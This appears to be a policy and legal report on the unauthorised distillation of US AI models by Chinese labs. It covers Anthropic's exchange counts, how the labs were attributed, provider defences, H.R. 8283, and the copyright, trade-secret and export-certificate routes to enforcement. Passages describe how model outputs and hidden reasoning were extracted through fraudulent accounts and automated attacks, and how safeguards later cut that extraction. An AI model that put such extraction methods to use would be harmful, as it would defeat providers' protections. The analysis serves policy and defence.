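Anthropic made its first detailed accusation on February 23, 2026, saying that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours.

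In June Anthropic also accused Alibaba. According to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Anthropic said operators affiliated with Alibaba made 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5.

The September report gave counts for five campaigns, totaling about 190 million exchanges. Alibaba accounts for nearly 80% of them. The counts cover periods of very different lengths, so the last column gives a rough daily average for each campaign.

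| Company | Exchanges observed | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total was about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. Anthropic may have observed DeepSeek during an unusually busy fortnight, so the rates are no better than the totals for ranking the companies.

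Anthropic's two counts of Alibaba's exchanges overlap in May and early June, so they cannot be added together. If the June count was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges took place between June 6 and the end of July. Alibaba would then have more than tripled its daily rate in the weeks when Anthropic was publicly accusing it. Otherwise, Anthropic missed a large part of the earlier traffic in its first count. In either case, Anthropic was far from controlling the problem that summer.

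### Naming the companies behind the accounts

Anthropic had to infer which laboratories were using the fraudulent accounts. In February it said that it had matched IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of the requests attributed to MiniMax also fitted the company's published product plans.

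Anthropic expressed high confidence in these attributions but has not published the underlying data, which would expose customers and help the next distiller hide. Outsiders therefore have to trust Anthropic on attribution, the step that matters most. Evidence that points to named employees is fairly strong if Anthropic read it correctly, but it shows less about whether their company's leaders ordered the work.

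The US government supports much of this account. On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distillation attacks. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the agencies said the attacks go back to at least late 2024 and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of them. Their list overlaps with Anthropic's, but it includes StepFun, which Anthropic did not accuse in September, and leaves out Xiaomi and SenseTime. The agencies may have relied partly on what the American developers told them, so their agreement may not be wholly independent.

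OpenAI was more cautious about a campaign it detected in July. The company counted 16,000 suspicious requests in two days from more than 4,000 users, and related activity among more than 15,000, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI attributed a core cluster to people associated with Moonshot but could not tell whether a single actor was behind the rest. Johnson (2026) observed in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence for the link.

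The accused laboratories have said little. Latent Space, a technology newsletter, noted after the February disclosure that none of the three had yet responded. Z.ai did not immediately answer a request for comment in October. In July Moonshot denied that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models. Moonshot's denial came before Anthropic's September report and does not quite contradict it, because Moonshot could have trained on some of Claude's answers while doing most of the work on K3 itself.

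Some officials claimed more than the later evidence supported. Fedasiuk recounts that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in July that Moonshot had built a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model. But in the Moonshot episode that Anthropic described in September, the vast majority of requests went to Anthropic's Opus models. The only attempt to copy Fable in Anthropic's account was by Zhipu, which gave up.

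### How much the rival models gained

The number of exchanges measures how much someone used Claude, not how much a rival model improved. For example, Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges in ten days to Zhipu, but Zhipu used most of them to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and about 770,000 passed through the main cleaning step. Alibaba's staff also used Claude to help build their internal systems for developing models. This broke Anthropic's terms and may have helped Alibaba a great deal, but it was programming help, not distillation.

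Distillation does not require a large number of exchanges. In January 2025, DeepSeek made small distilled versions of its own R1 model by training them on about 800,000 examples. By that standard, the 150,000 exchanges in the February report could have taught a model something useful, and 151 million is far more than a similar training run would use. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the laboratories harvested, but it has not shown how much any particular Chinese model gained.

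Measuring how much distillation from Claude helps would require comparing a model trained with Claude's answers to the same model trained without them. Only the laboratories could run that comparison, so outsiders have only circumstantial evidence. Anthropic said that Zhipu targeted the cyber skills of American models before the release of GLM-5.3, and The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that a US government centre then rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. This sequence suggests that distillation helped, but it does not show how good GLM-5.3 would have been without it.

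Views on how much distillation helps tend to match people's policy positions. Anthropic, which supports export controls on chips, argued in February that these laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on American models and so do not prove that the controls have failed. Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican, said that rivals could stay six to twelve months behind while spending 5 to 10% as much. Fedasiuk thinks distillation explains less than many in Washington believe. He credits DeepSeek's 2025 efficiency gains mainly to a change in its reinforcement learning, and he considers Moonshot's work on teams of agents its own. He thinks stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not halt it.

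It is not clear that a student model must remain worse than its teacher, because its developer can add its own training and learn from several teachers. The White House asserted in an April memorandum that models distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cyber abilities of an earlier Zhipu model, GLM 5.1.

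### Defences and what they cost

On October 12 Anthropic announced that it had reduced distillers' extraction of Claude's reasoning tokens by 90 to 99%, and that its system had a false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The company had restricted the movement of reasoning between accounts, added a two-stage filter to block extraction attempts, and banned tens of thousands of accounts.

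Anthropic called this early evidence, and it can only measure the extraction it detects. If some distillers looked like ordinary customers after the change, the later total would omit their extraction. The 10-to-100-fold figure covers reasoning, but paying customers can still see Claude's final answers. A student model can still learn from those, though probably less from each answer.

OpenAI has published results from a test, not an estimate from live traffic. It used automated attackers to try to recover hidden reasoning from its models, and their average success rate fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, which has updated safeguards. Outside researchers provide some evidence that providers have closed known gaps. Tom's Hardware describes a group that recovered reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in early July, reported the weakness, and could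 not repeat the attack afterwards. These findings do not show how well the defences will work against methods that the testers did not think of.

A strong defence at one company may also send distillers to another. Anthropic reported that Zhipu's staff moved from Fable to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. This is one reason OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillation in the spring, even though they compete for the same customers.

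Controls on resale and distillation can also burden honest customers. If a false-positive rate of 0.1% is measured per request, a business that sends a million requests a month could have up to 1,000 wrongly blocked. Anthropic has also warned developers that a newer protection may force them to adjust programs that rewrite earlier parts of a conversation, which many do for good reasons, such as shortening a long one. The company says it has turned away significant revenue.

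The main drawback of detecting distillation is the loss of privacy. Distillation requests can look harmless one at a time, so a provider has to compare requests across many accounts to find the pattern. Anthropic's September report shows how much the company can learn this way. The report described an engineer's work on a police case-management system in China, passwords for a Russian government database, and surveillance footage submitted by someone apparently linked to the Chinese military. Many readers will be glad that Anthropic noticed these cases, but a law firm or a hospital might wonder what else Anthropic's investigators can read.

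Some business customers have arrangements under which the provider keeps no record of their requests, so the provider can't search past requests for signs of resale. Anthropic found that the operator of the life-science platform had sent traffic through one such arrangement, and concluded that the safest way to offer advanced biology abilities would require keeping some data. But a bank with confidential loan files may have chosen the service because no records are kept.

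### H.R. 8283 and related bills

The main proposal in Congress is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced it on April 15, 2026, with John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee. The Foreign Affairs Committee amended it and approved it 43–0, according to The Lobby's page tracking the bill. It was not yet law in mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged its passage in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* as a way to buy time for safer development.

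As introduced, the bill covers "model extraction attacks" on closed models that Americans own. It defines an attack as extracting a model's capabilities without authorisation to build or improve another model, where the user gets around access controls, uses fraudulent credentials, or breaks terms that specifically prohibit such training. Training that the owner permits does not count. Officials may infer the purpose of a user's requests from their volume and pattern, their concentration on particular abilities, the use of coordinated accounts, or their timing relative to another model's development.

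The State Department would have 180 days to identify who has carried out such attacks and which foreign resellers have helped them. It would then publish the attackers' names. A committee of officials would vote on whether to put offenders on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that need an export licence to receive American goods or technology. The president could also freeze offenders' property in the United States. The draft seems to limit the Entity List vote to attacks that officials identify after the first assessment, while the property sanctions could also cover earlier ones.

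Resellers would face the same penalties if they knowingly gave excluded users access to American models. The bill exempts services that only help people in countries such as China reach the internet for free expression. Without this exemption, the makers of ordinary censorship-avoidance tools might have counted as accomplices.

A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would rely on guidance. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Harrigan and George Whitesides, a Democrat, want the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the normal sharing that helps open models improve.

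That definition is the weak point of H.R. 8283 because breaking a provider's terms is enough on its own to meet it, so a private contract would help decide whom the government may punish. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, relays the objection that such terms vary between companies and change often. Anthropic, for example, can change its terms on 30 days' notice. Under the bill as introduced, such a change could make currently permitted training grounds for sanctions a month later.

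The bill could also affect ordinary research, because it applies to any foreign person who carries out an attack, not only to people in China or Russia. A university group in London might ask a hosted model thousands of similar questions about one skill, share the work among several accounts, and train a small open model on the answers shortly before publishing a paper. That would show all of the bill's signs of bad purpose. The group would be safe if the provider's terms allowed the training, but it is unclear whether "competing AI models" includes a model that is free for anyone to use. American researchers doing the same thing would not face sanctions.

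The critics in the Taiwanese report propose listing a company only if it has committed both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also propose protecting safety research and open-source work, and publishing a summary of the evidence against each listed company. The summary would help with attribution, since without it the government might repeat a developer's accusation that outsiders could not check. Some evidence would have to stay secret, but a summary need not reveal how a provider detects attackers.

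Many people also find it hard to sympathise with the AI companies whose models are distilled. Authors, artists and news organisations are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission or payment, and The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* notes the irony of such companies complaining of data theft. The comparison is fair insofar as both practices involve learning from someone else's output, and it weakens the claim that training on another company's answers is theft in itself. But it does not excuse opening thousands of accounts under false names, and it has no bearing on whether a distilled model is safe.

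Fedasiuk argues that the government should punish the fraud but not distillation itself. A ban on distillation would be unenforceable, he argues, because any legitimate customer can train a model on saved answers. If providers could make their models impossible to distil, that would mainly protect two or three leading companies from everyone else. He also thinks the government already has the legal powers it needs. According to the Taiwanese report, however, the White House considers existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets inadequate for extraction on this scale. Under a rule limited to fraud, a French laboratory that paid for an account in its own name and trained a rival model on the answers would have broken its contract, but the provider would have to pursue it without the government's help.

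## Enforcing licence terms in court

Suppose a contractor for the invented London bank gives a friend a copy of the model, and the friend posts it on a public website. The developer had supplied the weights privately, and the bank had promised to keep them secret. Neither the friend nor the strangers who download the file promised anything, so under the rule of privity the developer cannot sue them for breach of contract. It needs a right that applies to people who never agreed to anything. If American law governs the dispute, the developer can try copyright or trade secrecy, and the provider of a hosted model can also try computer misuse law.

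Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that many of the terms developers attach to their models would fail in court. They knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its use restrictions, although misuse of Stable Diffusion, an image model with downloadable weights, offered an obvious test case. People used such models to make sexual images of real people without their consent, which the licences almost universally ban. The San Francisco city attorney sued the owners of websites that misused open models in this way, but the developers did not.

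### Who agreed to what

The bank signed a contract, so the developer has an ordinary contract claim against it. Fastcase, which supplies case law, brought a similar claim against a customer, Alexi, in November 2025. Fastcase accuses Alexi of using licensed data beyond the agreed purpose to train and run a competing legal research product, according to Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025). Alexi reportedly denied any breach.

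People can also enter a contract by clicking a button. Most American courts enforce online terms if the site gave reasonable notice of them through a conspicuous link, a standard that Henderson and Lemley consider easy to meet. Meta and Stability AI require people to accept terms before downloading from their official pages. But other people re-upload the same weights with the terms changed or missing, and someone who downloads one of these copies probably hasn't agreed to any terms. Many users must be in that position, since Jewitt and colleagues found that machine-learning licences rarely carried over from a model to the applications built on it.

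Courts have sometimes enforced terms attached to an object or piece of software against whoever holds it next. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this would work for AI, because the developer may have no property right in the weights for the terms to attach to.

A developer can sue a stranger for causing someone else to break a contract, a claim called tortious interference. The stranger must generally have known about the contract. Reddit, the discussion site, has made this claim against Anthropic for scraping its users' posts to train Claude. According to National Law Review's *Terms of Service Just Got Teeth* (2026), a California judge let the claim proceed in September 2026 because Reddit alleged that Anthropic kept scraping after learning that it lacked permission. The contractor's friend might be liable on this basis if he asked for the file and knew it was confidential. Someone who found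 the file on a website a month later did not cause anyone to break a contract.

### Conditions and promises

Copyright would avoid the privity problem, because the owner can sue anyone who copies the work without permission. A copyright licence gives that permission. If one of its terms is a condition, a user who breaks it has no permission, so the user's copying infringes copyright. If the term is only a promise (a covenant), a user who breaks it still has permission, so the owner can sue only for breach of contract, and can sue only someone who made the promise.

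*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) is the leading American case on open-source licences. Robert Jacobsen released software for controlling model trains under a licence that required users to credit the authors and mark their changes. He accused a company of copying it without doing either. The appeals court held that these terms were conditions of the licence, which meant Jacobsen could sue for copyright infringement.

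Henderson and Lemley cite *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) for a limit on this idea. Blizzard's terms for the game World of Warcraft banned bots, programs that play on the user's behalf. Another appeals court held that breaking a term infringes copyright only if the term is connected to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. The bot ban had no such connection, so players who broke it had broken a contractual promise but had not infringed copyright.

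Moonshot's rule that every copy of Kimi K3 must include the licence text is much like the terms in *Jacobsen*, because it concerns distribution. A ban on surveillance is closer to the bot ban in *MDY*, because an employer who uses a model to watch staff may make no more copies than one who uses it to take notes. After *MDY*, calling the ban a "condition" is unlikely to be enough to make it enforceable through copyright. So even if copyright covers model weights, it would probably help a developer enforce its rules on credit more than its rules on safety.

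### Whether weights have an author

American copyright requires a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision on March 2, 2026 (Tiwari, *Learning or Extraction?*, 2026). The case involved a picture that its owner said a machine had made alone. It did not decide whether copyright protects model weights, which engineers spend months producing, and Chae and colleagues note that there is still no settled precedent.

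Henderson and Lemley think most weights would fail the test for copyright protection. A developer chooses the training data and methods, but the training process sets the weights. The US Copyright Office compares a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, who decides how to carry them out. Henderson and Lemley think a developer's choices are at least as far removed from the final weights as a prompt is from its output. They also point out that copyright excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation", and that weights may fall under this exclusion.

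Henderson and Lemley distinguish model weights from compiled software, which courts protect even though it is also a long string of numbers that no human wrote by hand. They argue that a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, while nobody ever wrote a human-readable version of the weights. Copyright probably covers the small program that runs a model, but users can easily replace it. A developer could also claim copyright in its selection of training data, but collecting whatever is available on the internet is not very creative, and the United States has no separate right in databases.

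Asay (2026), in *Artificial Creators*, argues for a more generous idea of authorship, in which a person who conceives of a work and directs its making should count as an author even if AI does much of the expressive work. A developer would have difficulty extending this argument to weights, because Asay is proposing a change in the law and because a developer conceives of how the model should behave, not the numbers that make it do so. His proposal would also leave the exclusion for processes in place.

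Developers could also argue that the weights contain copies of works used in training, but they have good reason not to. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that if a model does contain such a copy, anyone who downloads the weights makes another. Both the developer and the strangers who downloaded the bank's model might then be liable to the works' copyright holders.

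### When copyright law overrides a contract

Under a rule called pre-emption, federal copyright law displaces state-law claims that are in substance copyright claims. Contract claims come under state law, so a court can reject one on this ground even if the defendant agreed to the terms. Pre-emption also applies to claims over material that copyright law deliberately leaves unprotected, such as the facts in a book. A court could therefore find that a developer's weights have no copyright, and then refuse to enforce the contract the developer wrote to make up for that.

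American courts disagree about when copyright law pre-empts a contract claim. Many ask whether the claim has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the appeals court in Chicago treated the agreement itself as enough, so contract claims there almost always survive. The appeals court in New York was stricter in 2022, when it held that copyright law pre-empted a claim by Genius, a website of song lyrics it did not own, that Google had copied its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Henderson and Lemley consider this almost exactly the situation in distillation, where a provider that doesn't own its model's answers tries to control who copies them.

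*X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) went further. X had sued Bright Data for scraping and selling public posts from X's social network. Judge William Alsup in California applied a test called conflict pre-emption and found that enforcing X's terms would obstruct the purposes of copyright law. X's users had given it only a non-exclusive licence to their posts, so it had no right to keep others from copying them. Its terms would have overridden fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission. They would also have restricted the use of material that Congress left free, such as user names.

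Judge Alsup distinguished X's standard terms for all users from "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties". A negotiated agreement between a developer and a bank therefore has a better chance of being enforced than a licence posted beside a download.

Henderson and Lemley consider terms that forbid training a rival model the most vulnerable. Courts may also object to these terms on competition grounds. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), an appeals court condemned a software licence that barred customers from competing for 99 years. A promise to pay usually survives pre-emption. A ban on impersonating people or writing malicious code also has a reasonable chance of surviving, because it protects interests largely unrelated to copying.

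The best answer to their pre-emption argument is Reddit's case against Anthropic. Anthropic had moved the case to federal court by arguing that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims. On March 30, 2026, Judge Trina Thompson, who sits in the same federal district as Alsup did, disagreed and sent it back to state court. According to Mondaq's *Northern District Of California Court Holds State Tort And Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026), she held that Reddit's ban on commercial scraping created obligations beyond those in copyright law. The September ruling also let the contract claim proceed. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025) had warned that contract claims over training might survive even if the training was fair use.

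These rulings weaken Henderson and Lemley's argument but do not refute it. Neither ruling decided whether Anthropic was liable, and both relied on the extra-element test, which does not address Alsup's question about the purposes of copyright law. The case is also awkward for Anthropic, because if its pre-emption argument had succeeded, rivals could have used it against Anthropic's own ban on training competing models. Henderson and Lemley predicted that developers who scrape the web would hesitate to sue for this sort of reason.

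Licence terms can also work without a court. A provider can close the account of a user who breaks them, and a bank's lawyers will usually tell the bank to follow a licence even if they doubt a judge would enforce it. Henderson and Lemley accept this but worry that the terms deter honest safety researchers more than criminals. Some policymakers no longer rely on licences to prevent harm. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) describes a group that moved its "do no harm" requirement out of the licence and into other standards, partly because licences are hard to enforce downstream.

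Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to ban harmful uses directly. California's AI Transparency Act obliges AI companies to require by contract that licensees keep the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. A company that learns that a licensee has disabled this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The licensee's duty to stop comes from the statute, so it does not depend on copyright, but it applies only to someone who counts as a licensee.

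### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. It needs no human author, which makes it attractive to AI companies. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say companies are turning to trade secret suits partly because they have little other protection.

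Weights supplied under a strict duty of confidence probably qualify as trade secrets, but weights posted for anyone to download do not. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* describes a January 2026 ruling that dismissed a woman's claim that OpenAI had taken ideas she developed in its public chatbot. The judge reasoned that she had voluntarily shared the ideas with a company that owed her no duty of confidence. A developer that gave weights to a customer without a confidentiality clause would have the same problem.

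Even after a leak, a person who obtains the model file can be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that it came from a breach of confidence. But the longer the file stays on public websites, the harder it is to argue that it is still secret, and a person who downloads it after thousands of others may have a good defence. The developer can still sue the original leaker for destroying the secret.

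Proving what a recipient knew is difficult. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused OpenAI of hiring xAI engineers to get xAI's secrets. A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2026 because xAI had still not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. The judge had said the original complaint merely pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, Blumberg reported in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*. xAI gave notice of an appeal in July.

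Trade secret law fits distillation less well, because anyone may lawfully work out a secret by studying a product, and any customer can get answers from a hosted model. Tiwari finds a possible way round this in *Compulife v. Newman*, where the defendants hired a hacker to collect 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. Any visitor could see each quote, but the appeals court accepted that the whole database could be secret and that using a bot to take so much of it could be improper. A provider could argue the same about millions of automated requests. But providers sell automated access, so a distiller that stays within its usage limits has taken only as much as it paid for.

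### Computer-misuse law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. Some courts used to treat any breach of a website's terms as exceeding access, but the Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Henderson and Lemley read the ruling to mean that people with lawful access break this law only if they enter a part of the system that is closed to them. A customer who trains a model on answers obtained through a valid account has not done so.

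Henderson and Lemley think a provider would have a stronger claim against someone who bypasses its login system. The false accounts that Anthropic described fall somewhere in between, because Anthropic's system let the accounts in but Anthropic would have refused the people behind them. Developers have even less legal protection for weights that people have downloaded, because someone who trains away a model's safeguards already has the whole model and doesn't need to break into anything.

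### How a Beijing court protected weights

A Chinese court has avoided the authorship problem by using competition law. Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, had trained a model that turns live video of people into cartoon characters. A rival, Yiruike, then launched a similar effect in its B612 camera app. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court compared the two models and found them nearly identical in architecture and in the data of their convolutional layers, the parts that detect visual patterns. According to National Law Review, Yiruike could not produce evidence that the models differed substantially.

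The court ruled for Douyin on appeal on March 31, 2025. China Law & Practice's *First-Ever AI Parameters Ruling* (2025) reports that the decision was the first in China to hold that a model's structure and parameters are competitive interests protected by the Anti-Unfair Competition Law. Douyin's claim rested on its investment in training the model, so it needed neither a contract with Yiruike nor a human author for the parameters. The court has since listed the decision among its landmark cases, according to China Services Info's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court highlights landmark cases to bolster tech innovation*. However, Yiruike was a business competing with Douyin, so the ruling may be of little use against a hobbyist who downloads a leaked file.

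### A leaker, a stranger and a distiller

The developer's strongest case is against a licensee who leaks the model. If someone at the bank had posted the weights, the bank would have broken its contract and probably misused a trade secret, and copyright would hardly matter. If a contractor leaked them, the outcome would depend more on the wording of the bank's contract with the developer, which might make the bank liable for everyone it shared the model with.

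The developer has a much weaker claim against a stranger who downloads the leaked weights, because the two have no contract, copyright in the weights is uncertain, and a trade secret claim requires proof of what the stranger knew. The developer would probably start by sending takedown notices to the websites hosting the file, as Meta did in 2023 when its first Llama model spread beyond the people it had approved. Henderson and Lemley recount that Meta gave up as copies multiplied and recipients began to dispute the notices. A takedown notice is a copyright claim, and if the uploader formally disputes it, the host may restore the file unless the developer sues. Suing means asking a judge to decide whether copyright protects the weights, and the developer may lose.

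A foreign company that distils a hosted model under its own account has broken the terms it accepted, though it can argue pre-emption. If it bought the answers from a data vendor, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, it may have no contract with the provider at all. Copyright would not help the provider, because the answers have no human author. Thomson Reuters had a stronger claim against ROSS Intelligence, which used its case summaries to build a rival legal search tool. People had written the summaries, so copyright protected them, and an appeals court ruled in September 2026 that ROSS's copying was not fair use. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* notes that the court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI.

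Suing abroad adds further obstacles. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of breaking its terms but had not announced any lawsuits against them (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*). An American judgment is of little use if the defendant has no assets in the United States and its home courts won't enforce it. The Douyin ruling doesn't clearly help either, because a distilled model has its own weights and the court's comparison would not show a match. An American provider that refuses Chinese customers might also struggle to show what business it had lost in China.

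### What a court can order

| Remedy | Licensee who leaks | Stranger who downloads the leak | Foreign company that distils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages | Available, up to any cap in the contract | Unlikely without proof of knowledge | Possible for breach of terms, but hard to collect |
| Injunction | Stops the licensee sharing more copies | Stops only the people the developer sues | Easiest to enforce against sales in the United States |
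| Takedown | Removes the licensee's uploads | Works until the uploader disputes it | No copied file to identify |
| Deletion | The contract may already require it | Possible for the copy and versions built from it | Would mean destroying weights the company trained itself |

Damages depend heavily on the type of claim. Rai's *Sony Music, Warner Chappell sue Anthropic over copyright infringement* reports that the two publishers, Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell, are seeking up to $150,000 for each song they say Anthropic wilfully infringed, and that the total could reach billions of dollars because the case covers tens of thousands of songs. A model would probably count as one work, and $150,000 is trivial next to the hundreds of millions of dollars it can cost to train one, so the developer would have to prove its actual losses to recover more. Trade secret awards can be far larger,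 and many recent ones have exceeded $100 million, according to Mondaq's *Can You Keep (An AI) Secret?*

Damages cannot make a secret confidential again, so the developer may care more about deletion. The music publishers want Anthropic to destroy infringing copies, and Apple, in a separate trade secret case, wants OpenAI to destroy any proprietary material it took. A judge willing to grant such orders could fairly easily extend one to a fine-tuned copy of a stolen model, since nearly everything in it came from the original. A distilled model would be harder. Its owner may have trained it mostly on lawful data, and nobody can remove only what the model learned from Claude. The judge would have to choose between destroying the defendant's own work and letting the defendant keep the benefit of the breach, perhaps for a fee.

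## End-user certificates and vetted access

An end-user certificate is a signed statement of who will use an exported item, where and for what, often with a promise not to pass it on without consent. Governments use these certificates to decide who may have an item before it leaves the supplier. Early checks matter for AI models because by the time a developer sues over a leak, copies have already spread. Export officials have long asked for certificates with arms and with dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Parts of this method have since appeared in a US scheme for foreign data centres and in Anthropic's restrictions on a model unusually good at finding software flaws.

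### Filling in a British certificate

If Britain controlled exports of AI models, the hypothetical London bank would apply for an export licence to send its fine-tuned model to the affiliate in Singapore. The affiliate, as end user, would complete the Department for Business and Trade's *End-user and Stockist undertaking form (EUU)* (2025), and the bank would submit it with the application. *End-user undertaking (EUU) form guidance* (2025) defines "items" to include software and technology, so the form could cover a file of weights without rewording.

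An official authorized to sign for the affiliate describes the item, the quantity and the intended use. The official also states whether the affiliate belongs to the country's armed forces or internal security forces, and gives the address where the affiliate will use or keep the item. The head office address is not acceptable if the model runs elsewhere. If the affiliate plans to build the model into a product that other people will use, it must also name the final users. That would be easy for the maker of a loan-report tool with one corporate customer, but an app maker could not list customers it doesn't have yet.

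Some of these answers are less informative for a model than for a machine. A quantity of one fully describes a shipment of one lathe, but the affiliate could make fifty copies of a model file within hours of receiving it.

By signing, the official promises that the affiliate will use the model for the stated purpose and not for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or the missiles that carry them. The affiliate also promises not to resell or transfer the model if it knows or suspects that someone will use it for such weapons, or if the transfer would breach sanctions. The form does not forbid selling the model to an ordinary local company, although the licence could. Only the promise about nuclear activities mentions copies, covering "the items, or any replica thereof".

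Officials check that the form matches the licence application, and they can ask for more information. They want the end user's logo or stamp but accept a scanned signature, and in 2025 they stopped requiring company letterhead, according to *Updated end user undertaking (EUU) and guidance* (2025). The exporter may verify any translation itself. These checks would probably catch careless mistakes more often than forgeries. The form records the facts as they stood on a single day, and the bank has six months from that day to submit its application.

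### Promises not to transfer without consent

The United States requires a stricter certificate for its most sensitive arms. Under the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Non-transfer and use assurances*, the foreign recipient, the foreign end user and the company applying for the licence must all sign. The foreign parties promise not to re-export, resell or otherwise dispose of the equipment outside the named country, or to any other person, without the State Department's written approval. If the end user is a private company, the department can require that company's government to sign as well. The government's signature helps authenticate the company and gives the United States a government to complain to if the equipment goes missing.

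China's rules for dual-use items resemble the American certificate more than the British one. Article 24 of the State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024) forbids end users to change the use of an item or transfer it to a third party without the commerce ministry's permission. The ministry may require a certificate issued or certified by the end user's government. When the buyer is a Chinese company, the ministry can issue the equivalent document to the foreign supplier's government.

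No international standard requires a country to ask for this much. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods, keeps a non-binding list of common assurances. Its *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018) includes the end user's details, the goods, their use and a signature among the essential items. Consent to re-export, on-site checks and certification by the end user's government are all optional. The 2022 revision of the list, published in Russian as *Консолидированный ориентировочный перечень широко применяемых обязательств конечного пользователя*, added an optional promise not to pass the goods to an unapproved user inside the importing country. The London bank's contractor would be such a user if nobody had approved it, even though the model never left London.

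### After a false statement

Under Article 25 of the Chinese regulation, an exporter that discovers that a certificate was forged, or obtained by fraud or bribery, must stop exporting at once and report it. The ministry can then investigate the end user. If the end user won't cooperate, the ministry may put it on a watchlist, which makes each later licence slower and harder to get. The ministry can put an end user that has broken its promises on a separate control list, and may then ban Chinese exporters from dealing with it in the items concerned.

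The ministry can also fine Chinese importers that break the promises they made to get its certificates. If the illegal revenue is 500,000 yuan or less, the fine is between 300,000 and 3 million yuan (roughly $44,000 to $440,000). A fine matters less to a foreign company with no assets in China, so the main threat to it is losing future supplies.

The threat of cutting off future supply works well for equipment that needs spare parts. A company that has a model's weights can keep running the model indefinitely and would lose only the next version. That loss may still matter to a bank, since developers replace their models every few months and it would not want to fall behind its competitors. The threat would hardly deter someone who wanted a particular model for a single attack.

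### The US scheme for data centres

Under the Validated End User scheme, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves recipients in advance so that their suppliers do not need a licence for every shipment. The scheme originally covered companies in China and India. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (Federal Register, 2024) extended it to data centres in other countries from October 2, 2024, mainly so that trusted operators could get advanced AI chips faster. BIS expected about ten applications.

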